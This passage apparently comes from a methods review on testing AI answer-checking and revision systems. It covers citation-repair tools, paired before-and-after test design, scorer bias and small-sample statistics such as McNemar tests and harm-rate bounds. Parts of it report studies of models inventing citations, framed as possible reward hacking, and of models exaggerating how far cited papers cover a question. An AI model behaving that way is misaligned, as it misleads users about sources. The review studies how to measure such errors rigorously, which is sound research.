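| CiteFix | 50% | 100% | 55% |
| RARR | 37% | 94% | 16% |

CiteFix can't delete anything, so it kept every correct claim and every invented one. When the right page was nearby, CiteFix found it more often than AtomCite did (81% against 68–73%). AtomCite's advantage came from combining corrected page numbers with deletion.

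AtomCite deleted about 8% of the correctly cited claims. At that rate, if 95 of 100 citations were correct, it would delete about eight correct claims to deal with at most five faulty ones.

The retention figure also appears to cover only the 318 claims that cited the right page from the start. Another 362 claims were true but cited the wrong page, and for about 31% of these the right page was more than two pages away. Under AtomCite's rules, the system deletes such claims even though the document supports them. Searching the whole document first might save some of them, but Qian and colleagues found that a wider search made the page corrections less accurate.

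AtomCite also worked on errors that models had made themselves. It acted on 97% to 99% of the 1,909 errors that remained after a human audit, and kept 88% to 95% of 450 claims that auditors had confirmed as supported. Its corrected page numbers were right only 51% to 59% of the time.

### Checking claims about earlier research

In Zyskind's study, published in November 2026, six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, answered questions about whether a research idea was new. They often exaggerated how much of the idea a cited paper had already covered. When all six received the same papers, they made 38 claims that a paper had answered the question or come close. An independent check by GPT-6 Astra found 26 of these claims wrong.

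Each system then checked its own claims separately, usually with the full text of the paper. These checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Deleting every rejected claim would have raised the share of correct claims from 32% to 64%, but would also have removed a quarter of the correct ones. With only 12 correct claims, the true share of correct claims that such checks keep could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%.

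In a larger set of constructed questions, three of the systems rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. But the wrong and correct claims came from different types of question, and a model supplied the reference judgments in both tests.

Zyskind used the checks to rebuild the answers instead of deleting claims. Each rebuilt answer followed a fixed template, first stating the system's separate yes/no judgment on whether the question had been studied, then explaining what the closest paper left unanswered. When all six systems were given the same papers, the share of answers that clearly described an open question as open rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models to begin with their judgment raised the share only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly studied.

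A rebuilt answer repeats any mistake in the judgments it is based on, and it can lose important content if the checks use too little evidence. On 30 questions that earlier papers had answered, GPT-6 Astra's rebuilt answers kept the relevant paper 73% of the time when the checks used only abstracts, and every time when they used the full text.

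## Designing a paired test of a check

Many of the results so far mix the effect of a check with something else, such as new drafts, extra computation or a scorer that favors the revised text. A paired test avoids much of this by comparing each draft with the checked version of the same draft:

1. **Write the plan.** Before running anything, the evaluator decides which questions to use, what counts as correct, how to treat missing or unreadable answers, and which result is the main one.
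2. **Freeze the drafts.** The model writes one draft per question, and the evaluator saves it with everything the model had seen.
3. **Run the check on the saved drafts.** The evaluator keeps every checked answer, including those the check left alone.
4. **Score without showing the version.** The scorer receives drafts and checked answers in random order and applies the same reference standard to all of them.
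5. **Match the pairs.** Only now does the evaluator put each draft next to its checked version and count the four outcomes.

Hiding from the scorer which version is which takes more than removing labels, because a revised answer may contain new citations or a revealing phrase such as "according to the source". The evaluator can strip notes that are not part of the answer but can't hide every clue. If the check left the text unchanged, the scorer should judge it once, and that judgment should count for both versions. Otherwise, an inconsistent scorer could record a change where none happened.

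### A worked case: tables with one missing value

Bronder's experiments, published in August 2026, follow most of this procedure. Each task is one of the small tables described earlier. The table lists five candidates and is missing one value, which the model can look up. The model has to name a candidate if exactly one qualifies and otherwise answer "not established".

In one case, a candidate needed YES in three fields to qualify. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and was missing the third value. Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the possibility that Emma's missing value was YES, which would mean two candidates qualified. The model then ruled her out because nothing confirmed the YES, and answered "Lucas" without using the lookup.

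The detection program tries both values for Emma. With NO, the correct answer is "Lucas", and with YES, it is "not established". Because the answers differ, the visible table can't support either one, and the program flags "Lucas" as unsupported.

Each visible table has two hidden versions, which Bronder calls worlds. The answer "Lucas" is right by luck in the version where Emma's value is NO, and wrong in the version where it is YES. The two versions look the same to both the model and the detection program, so the program can't use correctness as a clue.

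In the first experiment, 64 tables lacked a value that mattered. When the program flagged an answer, the system looked up the missing value and gave the model one more turn.

| Draft answer | Cases | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Unsupported, right by luck | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Unsupported, wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 64 | 54 | 64 |

The check fixed all 10 wrong answers and broke none of the 54 correct ones, lowering the error rate from 15.6% to 0. But 43 of the 54 correct answers never went through a second turn, so the check could have broken only 11. With so few, the true risk of breaking a correct answer could still be considerable (see the calculation in the next section).

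### Replaying the same moment with different evidence

The 64-case experiment gave the model new evidence and an extra turn at the same time, so it can't show which one fixed the answers. Bronder therefore ran a larger experiment with a no-information control, an extra turn in the same form as the check but without new evidence.

Qwen3-32B answered 256 new prompts twice each, and the program flagged 33 of the 512 responses. Bronder restored the exact conversation at each of those 33 points and continued it in three ways, with the same random seed each time:

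| Result of the lookup | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| A value that ruled out the model's answer | 33 of 33 |
| No value | 0 of 33 |
| A value that confirmed the model's answer | 0 of 33 |

The three lookup results were identical except for a one-character code, and the prompt defined each code. In Emma's case, A meant NO, B meant YES and U meant that the lookup had returned no value.

A model could pass such a test by learning to withdraw its answer whenever it saw a B. To rule this out, Bronder changed the meanings of A, B and C between prompts on a schedule fixed in advance. The model withdrew its answer in all 14 cases where A was the disqualifying value, all 10 where B was and all 9 where C was. In these cases, the content of the evidence caused the change, and an extra turn alone had no effect.

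### Why this design favors zero harm

A check can break a correct answer by raising a false alarm, finding misleading evidence or rewriting badly. Bronder's design excludes the first two, because a program computes exactly whether the missing value matters and the lookup always returns the true value for the right cell. The only remaining risk is that the model misuses a short, clear and correct piece of evidence. In the cardiology audit, by contrast, 39% of the flags were clear errors by the checker.

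The tasks are also artificial, and the model had to choose between two kinds of short answer instead of revising a paragraph. Every repair changed a definite answer to "not established". Bronder did not test whether evidence would lead the model to replace a premature "not established" with the right name.

The first experiment also included 32 control tables that already contained everything needed for the answer. In 30 of them, the system gave the model a redundant lookup result (in the other two, the model had used the lookup on its own). All 32 answers stayed correct, so the unneeded but true evidence introduced no errors. The experiment doesn't measure how often a check would intervene needlessly in ordinary use, because Bronder forced the intervention instead of using the rule to trigger it.

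A second model, a version of Gemma 4, used the lookup in all 512 of its first responses and never gave an unsupported answer. There was nothing to repair, so its recovery rate is undefined rather than zero. All 512 tables lacked a value, so a model that always uses the lookup would have done just as well. The result therefore doesn't prove that Gemma can distinguish cases that need evidence from cases that don't. The two models also used different prompt formats, and Gemma ran with sampling settings recommended for Qwen.

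### Measuring changes that happen by chance

Some systems, such as PANINI-DR, check findings while they are still working, so an evaluator can't keep a finished draft fixed and has to compare separate runs with and without the check. Some answers will differ between these runs by chance, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness.

*WatchPoint* (2026) shows how much results can vary between runs even without a check. It tested coding agents with and without a simulated user who gave feedback only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have matched, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. If those changes split evenly, an evaluator who treated the two runs as before and after a check would attribute about 56 fixes and 56 correct-to-wrong changes to a check that did nothing.

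The rate can also be much lower. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), between 0.7% and 2.7% of items changed at least once when three models repeated a set of tasks at temperature 0. An evaluator therefore has to measure chance changes on the system under test by running the version without the check at least twice.

Freezing the drafts removes this source of noise, but the checker, the reviser and the scorer can still vary. Running the check twice on the same drafts measures the variation in the check, and scoring some answers twice measures the variation in the scorer. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, for example, adding a task description to a judge's instructions changed 23.3% of its outcomes. But an average of 19.5% of outcomes already differed when each of the two setups was rerun unchanged, so the description accounts for only about 4 percentage points.

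A single changed answer proves little. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) compares two versions of a model by counting the answers that change in each direction. If the versions are equally good, a changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so only a clear imbalance is evidence of a difference. This reasoning applies when both versions produce fresh answers, but not when a check rewrites frozen drafts that are mostly correct. Random rewriting of those drafts breaks more answers than it fixes, and the evaluator should count that loss against the check.

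### Comparing with the same amount of computation

A check uses extra model calls that could instead be used for more attempts at the answer. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this tradeoff on 378 short programming tasks with three Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. When a program failed its tests, the model could retry up to eight times under one of four conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

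| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| The original task again, without the failed program | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and the test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Test results appear to help the smallest model by 12.2 points when compared with no retry, but it scored 6.1 points lower with them than when it started again. Models that saw their failed program repeated it almost exactly in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The disadvantage relative to starting afresh shrank as the models' first programs improved, and at 7B the conditions were too close to separate, so the result may not hold for much stronger models.

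Bronder did not compare the check with a fresh draft, but the published counts allow an estimate. In 29 of the 33 flagged cases, the other run of the same prompt gave no unsupported answer. Redrafting the flagged answers might have removed most of the failures too, because the model usually used the lookup on its own.

The evaluator also has to state what "equal" means. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) gives each condition the same number of generated outputs, but outputs can differ greatly in length. In Verma's test of the smallest model, starting over used 63,000 output tokens and the written diagnosis used 345,000. For a check that searches for sources, a fair comparison condition could run the same number of searches before drafting.

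### What counts as no information

The uninformative turn in Bronder's replays did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. Many studies use a weaker control, a notice that the answer was incorrect. That notice is useful information. On a multiple-choice question, for example, it rules out one option.

Detailed feedback sometimes adds nothing beyond the effect of such a notice. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) had models write software tests and measured how many planted faults the tests caught. Compared with repeated attempts without feedback, real feedback lowered a Qwen2.5 model's score by 6.1 points and raised a Qwen3.5 model's score by 2.7. Placebo feedback, which gave a rough sense of progress but no specific findings, had nearly the same effects (−6.2 and +3.2 points). Without the placebo, the results would have suggested that the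 newer model could use the findings.

In other tasks, the content of the feedback matters a great deal, so a builder can't assume whether it will matter. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) had models translate ordinary sentences into a formal language for timing requirements. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher when the feedback identified the faulty part than when it was a general request to try again.

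The control should also include both correct and wrong drafts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures how often models abandon correct answers after pushback without new information, and how often they correct wrong answers after receiving evidence. A test of a check also needs correct drafts with evidence, because a misleading source can introduce errors, and wrong drafts without it, because another turn alone may help the model correct them.

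### Including drafts that need no correction

When most drafts are correct, a random sample may contain too few wrong ones to measure the recovery rate. The evaluator can then add more wrong drafts, as long as they put every draft through the same check and report R and H separately.

Suppose a test uses 100 wrong and 100 correct drafts, and the check fixes 40 of the wrong ones and breaks 5 of the correct ones. Accuracy in this sample rises by 17.5 points. But if 95% of drafts in the real system are correct, the same rates (R = 40%, H = 5%) lower accuracy by 2.75 points (0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 5 = −2.75).

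The added cases should also be typical of their kind. Especially difficult drafts are useful for finding weaknesses but can't show how often those weaknesses occur.

### Trap: using the answer key to decide what to revise

In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) had nine models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions. To save money, they used the answer key to limit second attempts to questions a model had answered wrong. Before the second attempt, the model wrote notes on its mistakes with the correct answer provided, and software removed that answer from most of the notes. Accuracy rose significantly for every model and every type of note.

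Renze and Guven had models revise only wrong answers, so they acknowledge that the count of correct-to-wrong changes "will always be zero". Their experiment can show which notes help a model whose answer is known to be wrong, but not whether a check would improve a system that has no answer key.

A gain in accuracy may mean little if the reviser receives only wrong answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers to four-option questions are correct, and a reviser replaces each answer it receives with one of the other three options at random. If it receives only the 200 wrong answers, it fixes about 67 and raises accuracy from 80% to almost 87%. If it receives all 1,000, it still fixes about 67 but breaks all 800 correct ones.

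Verma's experiment has the same limitation, because the tests that scored the programs also decided which ones to retry. This doesn't favor any of the four retry conditions, but none of them could break a working program. Bronder's rule instead selects answers by their support, so 11 correct answers went through the check.

### Trap: scoring with the model that did the checking

A model that accepts a wrong claim as the checker will probably accept it again as the scorer, so the evaluation will miss the error. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise answers with and without a user's feedback, then asked a judge which revision was better. For revisions by the small model Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the revision with feedback in 80.8% of the cases where it should have won. Qwen3-8B, judging its own revisions, did so in 67.6%.

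Using a different judge does not always solve the problem. When Gemini 3 Flash made the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each chose correctly in fewer than 55% of cases, little better than chance. The stronger judge apparently missed the same problems as the model that made the revisions.

Averaging several judges doesn't remove errors they share. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors and the bias in an agent's grades for its own work. It was 0.36 for a judge that used the same model but was told to be critical, 0.33 for the average of three judges, and only 0.05 for a judge that looked up information.

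An evaluator can vet a judge before relying on it by having it answer the test questions itself and comparing its answers with the answer key. Gozel found that this inexpensive test predicted where a judge would be unreliable, and that a larger model was not always the better judge.

### Correcting for a scorer with known error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen developed in 1978. Let s be the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts and t the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is A, the scorer will report

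**Reported accuracy = A × s + (1 − A) × (1 − t)**

Solving this for A gives the correction:

**Corrected accuracy = (reported accuracy + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)**

Suppose s is 90% and t is 70%, as in an example from Lee and colleagues. The scorer then overstates accuracy when fewer than 75% of answers are correct and understates it when more are. If a check raises true accuracy from 80% to 90%, measured accuracy rises from 78% to 84%. The correction recovers the true figures: (0.78 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.80, and (0.84 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.90. When s and t are the same for both versions, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by s + t − 1, so here a gain of 10 points is measured as 6.

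To estimate s and t, people have to label a sample of answers that the scorer has also judged. In an example by Lee and colleagues with the same error rates, it took about 200 labels to narrow the uncertainty in a single accuracy figure to a range of 10 points, even with unlimited test answers.

The correction also fails to give a useful estimate when the scorer reports no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that recognized only about a fifth of the types of problem in conversations with a transaction agent. When such a judge reports a problem rate of 0%, only independent human labels can show how many problems it missed.

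Correcting the two accuracy figures does not correct R and H. Suppose a check rewords 100 correct answers without harming any, and the scorer makes independent errors on the two wordings. If s is 90%, the scorer accepts about 90 of the drafts, then rejects about 9 of those after rewording. The apparent harm rate is 10%, although the true rate is zero. A person should therefore review every pair whose label changed, and a sample of the other pairs to find changes the scorer missed.

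### When the scorer treats the two versions differently

A revised answer may sound more careful or cite more sources than the draft, which can affect the scorer. Suppose the scorer in the example above accepts 30% of wrong drafts but 50% of wrong revisions, because the revisions have citations. If 80% of answers are correct both before and after the check, measured accuracy rises from 78% to 82% even though true accuracy has not changed. Correcting both figures with the scorer's error rates on drafts increases the false gain from 4 points to 6.7.

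Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that applying a judge's error rates on an old version of a coding agent to a new version increased the error in the measured difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that human labels from both sides of a comparison can estimate or limit such a bias. For a check, this means labeling both drafts and checked answers.

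A judge with a good overall score can still have different error rates in the conditions being compared. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then used different follow-up prompts to see whether the models would make claims about them. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts, although each rate is based on few cases.

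On 300 matched cases, the scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that expressed certainty than after a neutral one. A separate model that relabeled the same responses found a difference of only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Neither rater was human, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily the true one.

Crayton also tried to correct another comparison using separate error rates for each prompt. The result was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which was too wide to be useful. Directly labeling both responses to the same question gave a much more precise estimate.

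### Unequal label errors in a study of fake citations

Unequal errors can also hide part of an effect. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether asking for citations leads models to invent them. Twelve open-weight models answered 900 questions under four prompts. One prompt asked for at least two citations, and another asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning citations. Comparing the two separates the effect of asking for citations from the effect of asking for a longer answer.

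A program first looked up each citation in databases. A language model with web search then reviewed only the citations the program had not confirmed and accepted the rest. Naboulsi checked 20 confirmed citations by hand, without seeing the program's evidence, and found that only 12 were real.

This error did not affect the two prompts equally. It could change the label of 26.4% of answers to the prompt that asked for citations, but only 14.6% of answers to the prompt that asked for length. Naboulsi had the model review the 6,852 citations at risk and recalculated the difference for models that had gone through post-training:

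| Labels | Asked for citations | Asked for length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first planned | 57.3% | 44.7% | 12.6 points |
| After the extra review | 73.8% | 45.5% | 28.4 points |

The percentages are estimated shares of answers with at least one invented citation. The effect stayed in the same direction but more than doubled in size.

An earlier validation did not reveal the problem. The complete scoring procedure agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 citations, but 88% of those citations were real, so calling them all real would have achieved 88% agreement. On a later sample with more invented citations, the procedure's weighted accuracy was 71.9%, against 54.6% for calling everything real. Naboulsi assigned all the human labels, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed.

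The judge also changed during the study. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of questions, models and prompts had hardly changed. The change did not obviously favor any of the four prompts, because each period contained similar shares of them. If all the drafts were scored before the checked answers, a shift like this would look like an effect of the check. Scoring the drafts and checked answers in random order prevents this.

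Having people label every answer may be simplest for a small test. In Li's study of coding agents, adding a judge's verdicts to 80 tasks with reliable labels narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An evaluator who sees the results first can choose, even unintentionally, the exclusions or outcome measure that make the check look best. Bronder fixed all 512 first responses in advance and allowed one attempt at each, with no replacements. Four responses that ran out of space stayed in the total but did not count as unsupported answers.

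Exclusions need particular care if the check can influence them. Naboulsi's main analysis left out answers whose citations were all unverifiable, but the prompt or the model's training could affect how many such answers there were. A second analysis kept every answer by counting these citations as fabricated, and it reached the same conclusions. Similarly, someone testing a check shouldn't drop the answers that the check withheld or made unreadable.

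The plan also has to specify when scoring will stop. Partway through the scoring, Naboulsi tested whether the change in the judge had affected the prompts differently and got a p-value of 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold. With all the data, the p-value was 0.12, so stopping at the first result would have led to a different conclusion.

A threshold set in advance makes it harder to explain away a failure. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) required a judge to give the same complete ranking for at least 99 of 100 identical requests repeated at least a day later. The judge did so for 78, and the study reports a failed test. But a plan can also be wrong. Gozel's rule for selecting tasks excluded all four candidates, so Gozel reported the results for all of them and described the rule as a design error. Recording every departure from the plan lets readers judge such decisions.

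Readers also need to know that the researchers wrote their plan before running the test. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses, exclusions and statistical models before querying any language model. Bronder and Li kept their plans in private repositories, and Li notes that a private repository's history can't provide the same assurance as an independent timestamp.

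## Reporting results from a small paired test

In a test with 20 or 60 cases, chance can make a check look better or worse than it is, so a report has to state how far the true rates could be from the observed ones. All the calculations start from the four possible outcomes for each case in a paired test: the answer stayed correct, stayed wrong, changed from wrong to correct (a fix), or changed from correct to wrong.

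### McNemar's exact test

Suppose 9 of 20 drafts are correct. A check fixes 8 of the 11 wrong ones and breaks 1 of the 9 correct ones, leaving 16 correct. McNemar's exact test uses only the 9 answers whose correctness changed, called discordant pairs. The other 11 provide no evidence about whether the check fixes more answers than it breaks.

If the check were equally likely to fix or break an answer, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. The chance of at most one correct-to-wrong change among nine would be (1 + 9) ÷ 2^9, or 10/512. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

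In general, if n pairs are discordant and s is the smaller of the two counts,

**p = 2 × (number of ways to choose 0, 1, … or s of the n pairs) ÷ 2^n**

If the check makes as many fixes as correct-to-wrong changes, p is 1. In Bronder's 64-case experiment, the check made 10 fixes and no correct-to-wrong changes, so p is 2 ÷ 2^10, or about 0.002.

The table shows the smallest number of fixes that gives a p-value below 0.05.

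| Correct-to-wrong changes | Fixes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 |

A test with only five discordant pairs can't reach significance, because even five fixes and no new errors give p = 0.0625.

The p-value doesn't measure the size of the improvement. Eight fixes and one new error give p = 0.039 whether the test had 20 cases or 200, but the net gain is 35 percentage points with 20 cases and 3.5 with 200.

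The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios without a real difference. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test had an average false positive rate of 0.9%, far below the permitted 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate averaged 2.1% in the same range and did not exceed 5% in any scenario.

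For 8 fixes and 1 new error, the mid-p value is the exact p-value of 0.039 minus 9/512, or 0.021. Choosing between the exact test and mid-p can change the conclusion. In a medical study that Fagerland and colleagues reanalyzed, 7 of 21 children changed in one direction and 1 in the other, which gives p = 0.070 with the exact test and 0.039 with mid-p. An evaluator therefore has to choose between them before seeing the counts.

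### An interval for the net change

A report also needs a range of plausible values for the net change. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating it from the difference on each question, which is more precise than comparing two separate accuracy figures. The interval works well with many questions, but it relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve.

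Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals in simulations with 3 to 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, a 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. After Bronder's check, all 64 answers were correct, which would shrink the simple formula's interval to a single point at 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 94.3% to 100%.

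The same problem affects paired comparisons. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (Gwozdz and Both, 2025) compares two models on 28 questions about fire safety. In one condition, both models answered every question correctly, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0.0 to 0.0 points for the difference. It calls its intervals Newcombe intervals, but the numbers match the simple formula. Newcombe's method would give about −12 to +12 points.

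A binomial interval, the kind used for a single proportion, is suitable for the net change only if one type of change is absent. With 10 fixes and no new errors in 64 cases, the net reduction is simply the share of cases fixed. With 8 fixes and 1 new error, a case can count as +1, 0 or −1, so the net gain of 7 is no longer a count of successes. Treating it as one makes the interval too narrow:

| Method for 8 fixes and 1 new error in 20 cases | 95% interval for the net change, in points |
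|---|---|
| Newcombe | 6.2 to 56.8 |
| Tango | 6.6 to 58.5 |
| Bonett–Price | 5.4 to 58.2 |
| Simple formula based on paired differences | 9.3 to 60.7 |
| Binomial interval for 7 of 20 (unsuitable) | 15.4 to 59.2 |

Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals of the two accuracies and adjusts for the pairing. Tango's contains every net change that a score test, a relative of McNemar's test, wouldn't reject. The Bonett–Price interval is the easiest to calculate by hand. It adds one to the number of fixes, one to the number of new errors and two to the number of cases. If f and h are the resulting shares of fixes and new errors, and N is the original number of cases, the interval is

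**f − h ± 1.96 × √[(f + h − (f − h)²) ÷ (N + 2)]**

For the example, f is 9/22 and h is 2/22, which gives 31.8 points plus or minus 26.4.

Guidance on paired intervals is still changing. Bowyer and colleagues recommended a Bayesian method in 2025, but in September 2026 Arawjo reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and controlled false positives better. Arawjo and Bowyer's team both advise against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the test cases, because they are too narrow in small tests. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

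### What "zero harm" means

A check that broke no correct answers in the test could still have a true harm rate above zero. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound is the highest harm rate reasonably compatible with the number of correct answers broken. If the true rate equaled the one-sided 95% bound, a number that low or lower would occur 5% of the time.

When the count is zero, the calculation is simple. If the check breaks each correct answer with probability H, the chance of seeing no harm in n answers is (1 − H)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

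**Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If an event never occurs in n cases, the rule of three approximates the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate as 3 ÷ n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes a formula that also works for other confidence levels.

The bound depends heavily on which answers the evaluator counts. In Bronder's experiment, zero harm has three possible denominators:

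| What the rate measures | Observed | One-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often any case goes from correct to wrong | 0 of 64 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| How often the check breaks a correct draft (harm rate, H) | 0 of 54 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| How often it breaks a correct draft that it acts on | 0 of 11 | 23.8% | 27.3% |

The first row includes ten drafts that were already wrong, so the check could not have made them wrong. The second row gives the harm rate across the 54 correct drafts, but the check did not change 43 of them. Only the third row measures how often the check makes a correct draft wrong when it changes one.

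That risk matters when someone uses the check elsewhere. In this experiment, the check acted on about 20% of the correct drafts. If a less reliable checker flagged half of all correct drafts, and the true damage rate among flagged correct drafts were 23.8%, the system would break about 12% of its correct answers, more than twice the 5.4% bound.

Drug-safety researchers face a similar choice of denominator. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients in one age group. A subgroup is smaller than the full sample, so its upper bound is higher.

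A zero count also depends on how carefully the evaluator looked for harm. If the scorer recognized only half of the correct answers that the check made wrong, finding none among 54 correct drafts would rule out only true harm rates above about 11%.

In a small test, the true rate of harm can be even more uncertain when the check makes a single harmful change. In the 20-case example, the check broke 1 of 9 correct drafts (11%), but the one-sided upper bound on the rate is 43%.

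The number of correct drafts needed rises quickly as the acceptable harm rate falls:

| To bound the harm rate below | Correct drafts needed, with no harm observed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

At the 84% draft accuracy in Bronder's experiment, an evaluator would need about 355 cases to get 299 correct drafts. If the check makes one correct draft wrong, the evaluator needs 473 correct drafts to keep the bound below 1%.

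A lower and an upper one-sided 95% bound together form a 90% interval, because each has a 5% chance of missing the true value on its own side. Bronder reports one-sided bounds of 8.7% and 25.1% for the net error reduction. The two-sided 95% interval is wider, from 7.8% to 26.9%.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, but several runs of one question, or several claims from one answer, tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Treating its members as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small.

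Bronder replayed 33 cases from 31 prompts, and the model kept every answer that the evidence confirmed. The upper bound on harm is 8.7% counting every case and 9.2% counting each prompt once, so clustering by prompt matters little here. Bronder also scored 66 continuations with informative evidence, two per case, but based the bounds on the 33 cases because both continuations of a case started from the same point.

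Clustering can matter much more. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which contains translations of the same mathematics problems.

A common approximation for the effective number of independent claims is the total number of claims divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims per answer and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same answer. If 30 answers contain 18 claims each and r is 0.1, the 540 claims provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. The cardiology audit had a similar problem, since its 606 flags came from 160 distinct claims.

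Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows how accounting for clustering can make a significant result non-significant. The study tested one-pass and two-pass AI code review on eight files with planted defects, running each version three times per file. The one-pass review found the defect in 14 of 24 runs, and the two-pass review found it in 22. An ordinary test that treated the runs as independent gave p = 0.017.

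| File | Found with one pass | Found with two passes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| D | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| E | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three other files | 3 of 3 each | 3 of 3 each |

The two-pass version did better on five files, and the versions tied on the other three. If neither version were better, each of the five differences would be equally likely to go either way, giving 2^5 = 32 equally likely patterns. Only two are as extreme as the observed one, with all five differences favoring the same version, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The same correction changed the p-value of another comparison in the study from 0.019 to 0.109.

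Most of the apparent gain came from differences between the two versions' first passes, although both used the same first-round instructions. Kwon also compared the results after the first and second passes of the same runs. The two-pass version had already found the defect in 20 runs after its first pass, and the second pass added only two of the eight extra detections.

In these runs, the second pass lost none of the defects that the first had found. Kwon reports this as 0 of 24, but the first pass had found a defect in only 20 of those runs, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the loss rate. The 20 runs came from at most eight files, and with eight independent cases the bound would be 31%.

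Large studies can have the same problem. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had models translate problems into formal specifications that a solver can process. In one method, a program looked for errors and accepted only revisions that reduced them. On planning problems, this method fixed 104 wrong results and made 12 correct ones wrong, while review by the model itself fixed 159 and made 254 wrong. Each method was tested on 2,400 results, but these came from only 300 distinct problems. The program's advantage is large, but an interval that treated the 2,400 results as independent would be too narrow.

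Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a system's answers vary. Miller recommends averaging the results for each question and using the question as the unit of analysis. In an example where questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four runs reduce it by half. More runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator with time for more runs therefore usually learns more by adding new questions.

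### How many cases to plan for

Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Kwon calculated it for eight files, assuming that the better version never does worse. Power reaches 80% only if the better version has about an 80% chance of winning on each file. If that chance is 50%, power is only 14.5%, and the study would need 15 files to reach 80%.

The test's power depends on how often the check fixes errors and how often it introduces new ones, across all cases. The next table gives the approximate number of independent cases needed for 80% power at the 0.05 level. Rows where the check introduces no errors use the exact test, and the others use a standard approximation.

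| Cases fixed | Cases changed from correct to wrong | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 78 |
| 10% | 2% | 145 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 5% | 0% | 157 |
| 5% | 2% | 610 |

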